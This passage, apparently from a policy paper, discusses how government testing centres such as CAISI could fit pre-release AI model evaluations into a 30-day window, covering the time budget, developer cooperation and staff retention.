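Suppose a team has done all the preparation it can. It might then spend four days installing the model and adapting the software, 18 days testing, five days having experts check the results, and three days writing the report. That would take up the entire 30-day window. If confidentiality negotiations took two weeks of it, the team would have to cut testing from 18 days to four.

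The developer's cooperation is the hardest part to prepare. OpenAI and Los Alamos took nearly seven months to get o3 running on Venado, and what they learned would not help much with a different developer whose model needed different chips. Each developer and testing center should rehearse with an older model before anyone depends on the arrangement.

Regular practice would also make the jobs more attractive. Talented researchers will not stay for years waiting for an emergency, and a tester who last examined a model 18 months ago may be badly out of date. A center could test a new public model every few months, with the same staff and 30-day deadline as for an unreleased one. This work would be useful even in a quiet year, because CAISI needs evaluations of public models too.
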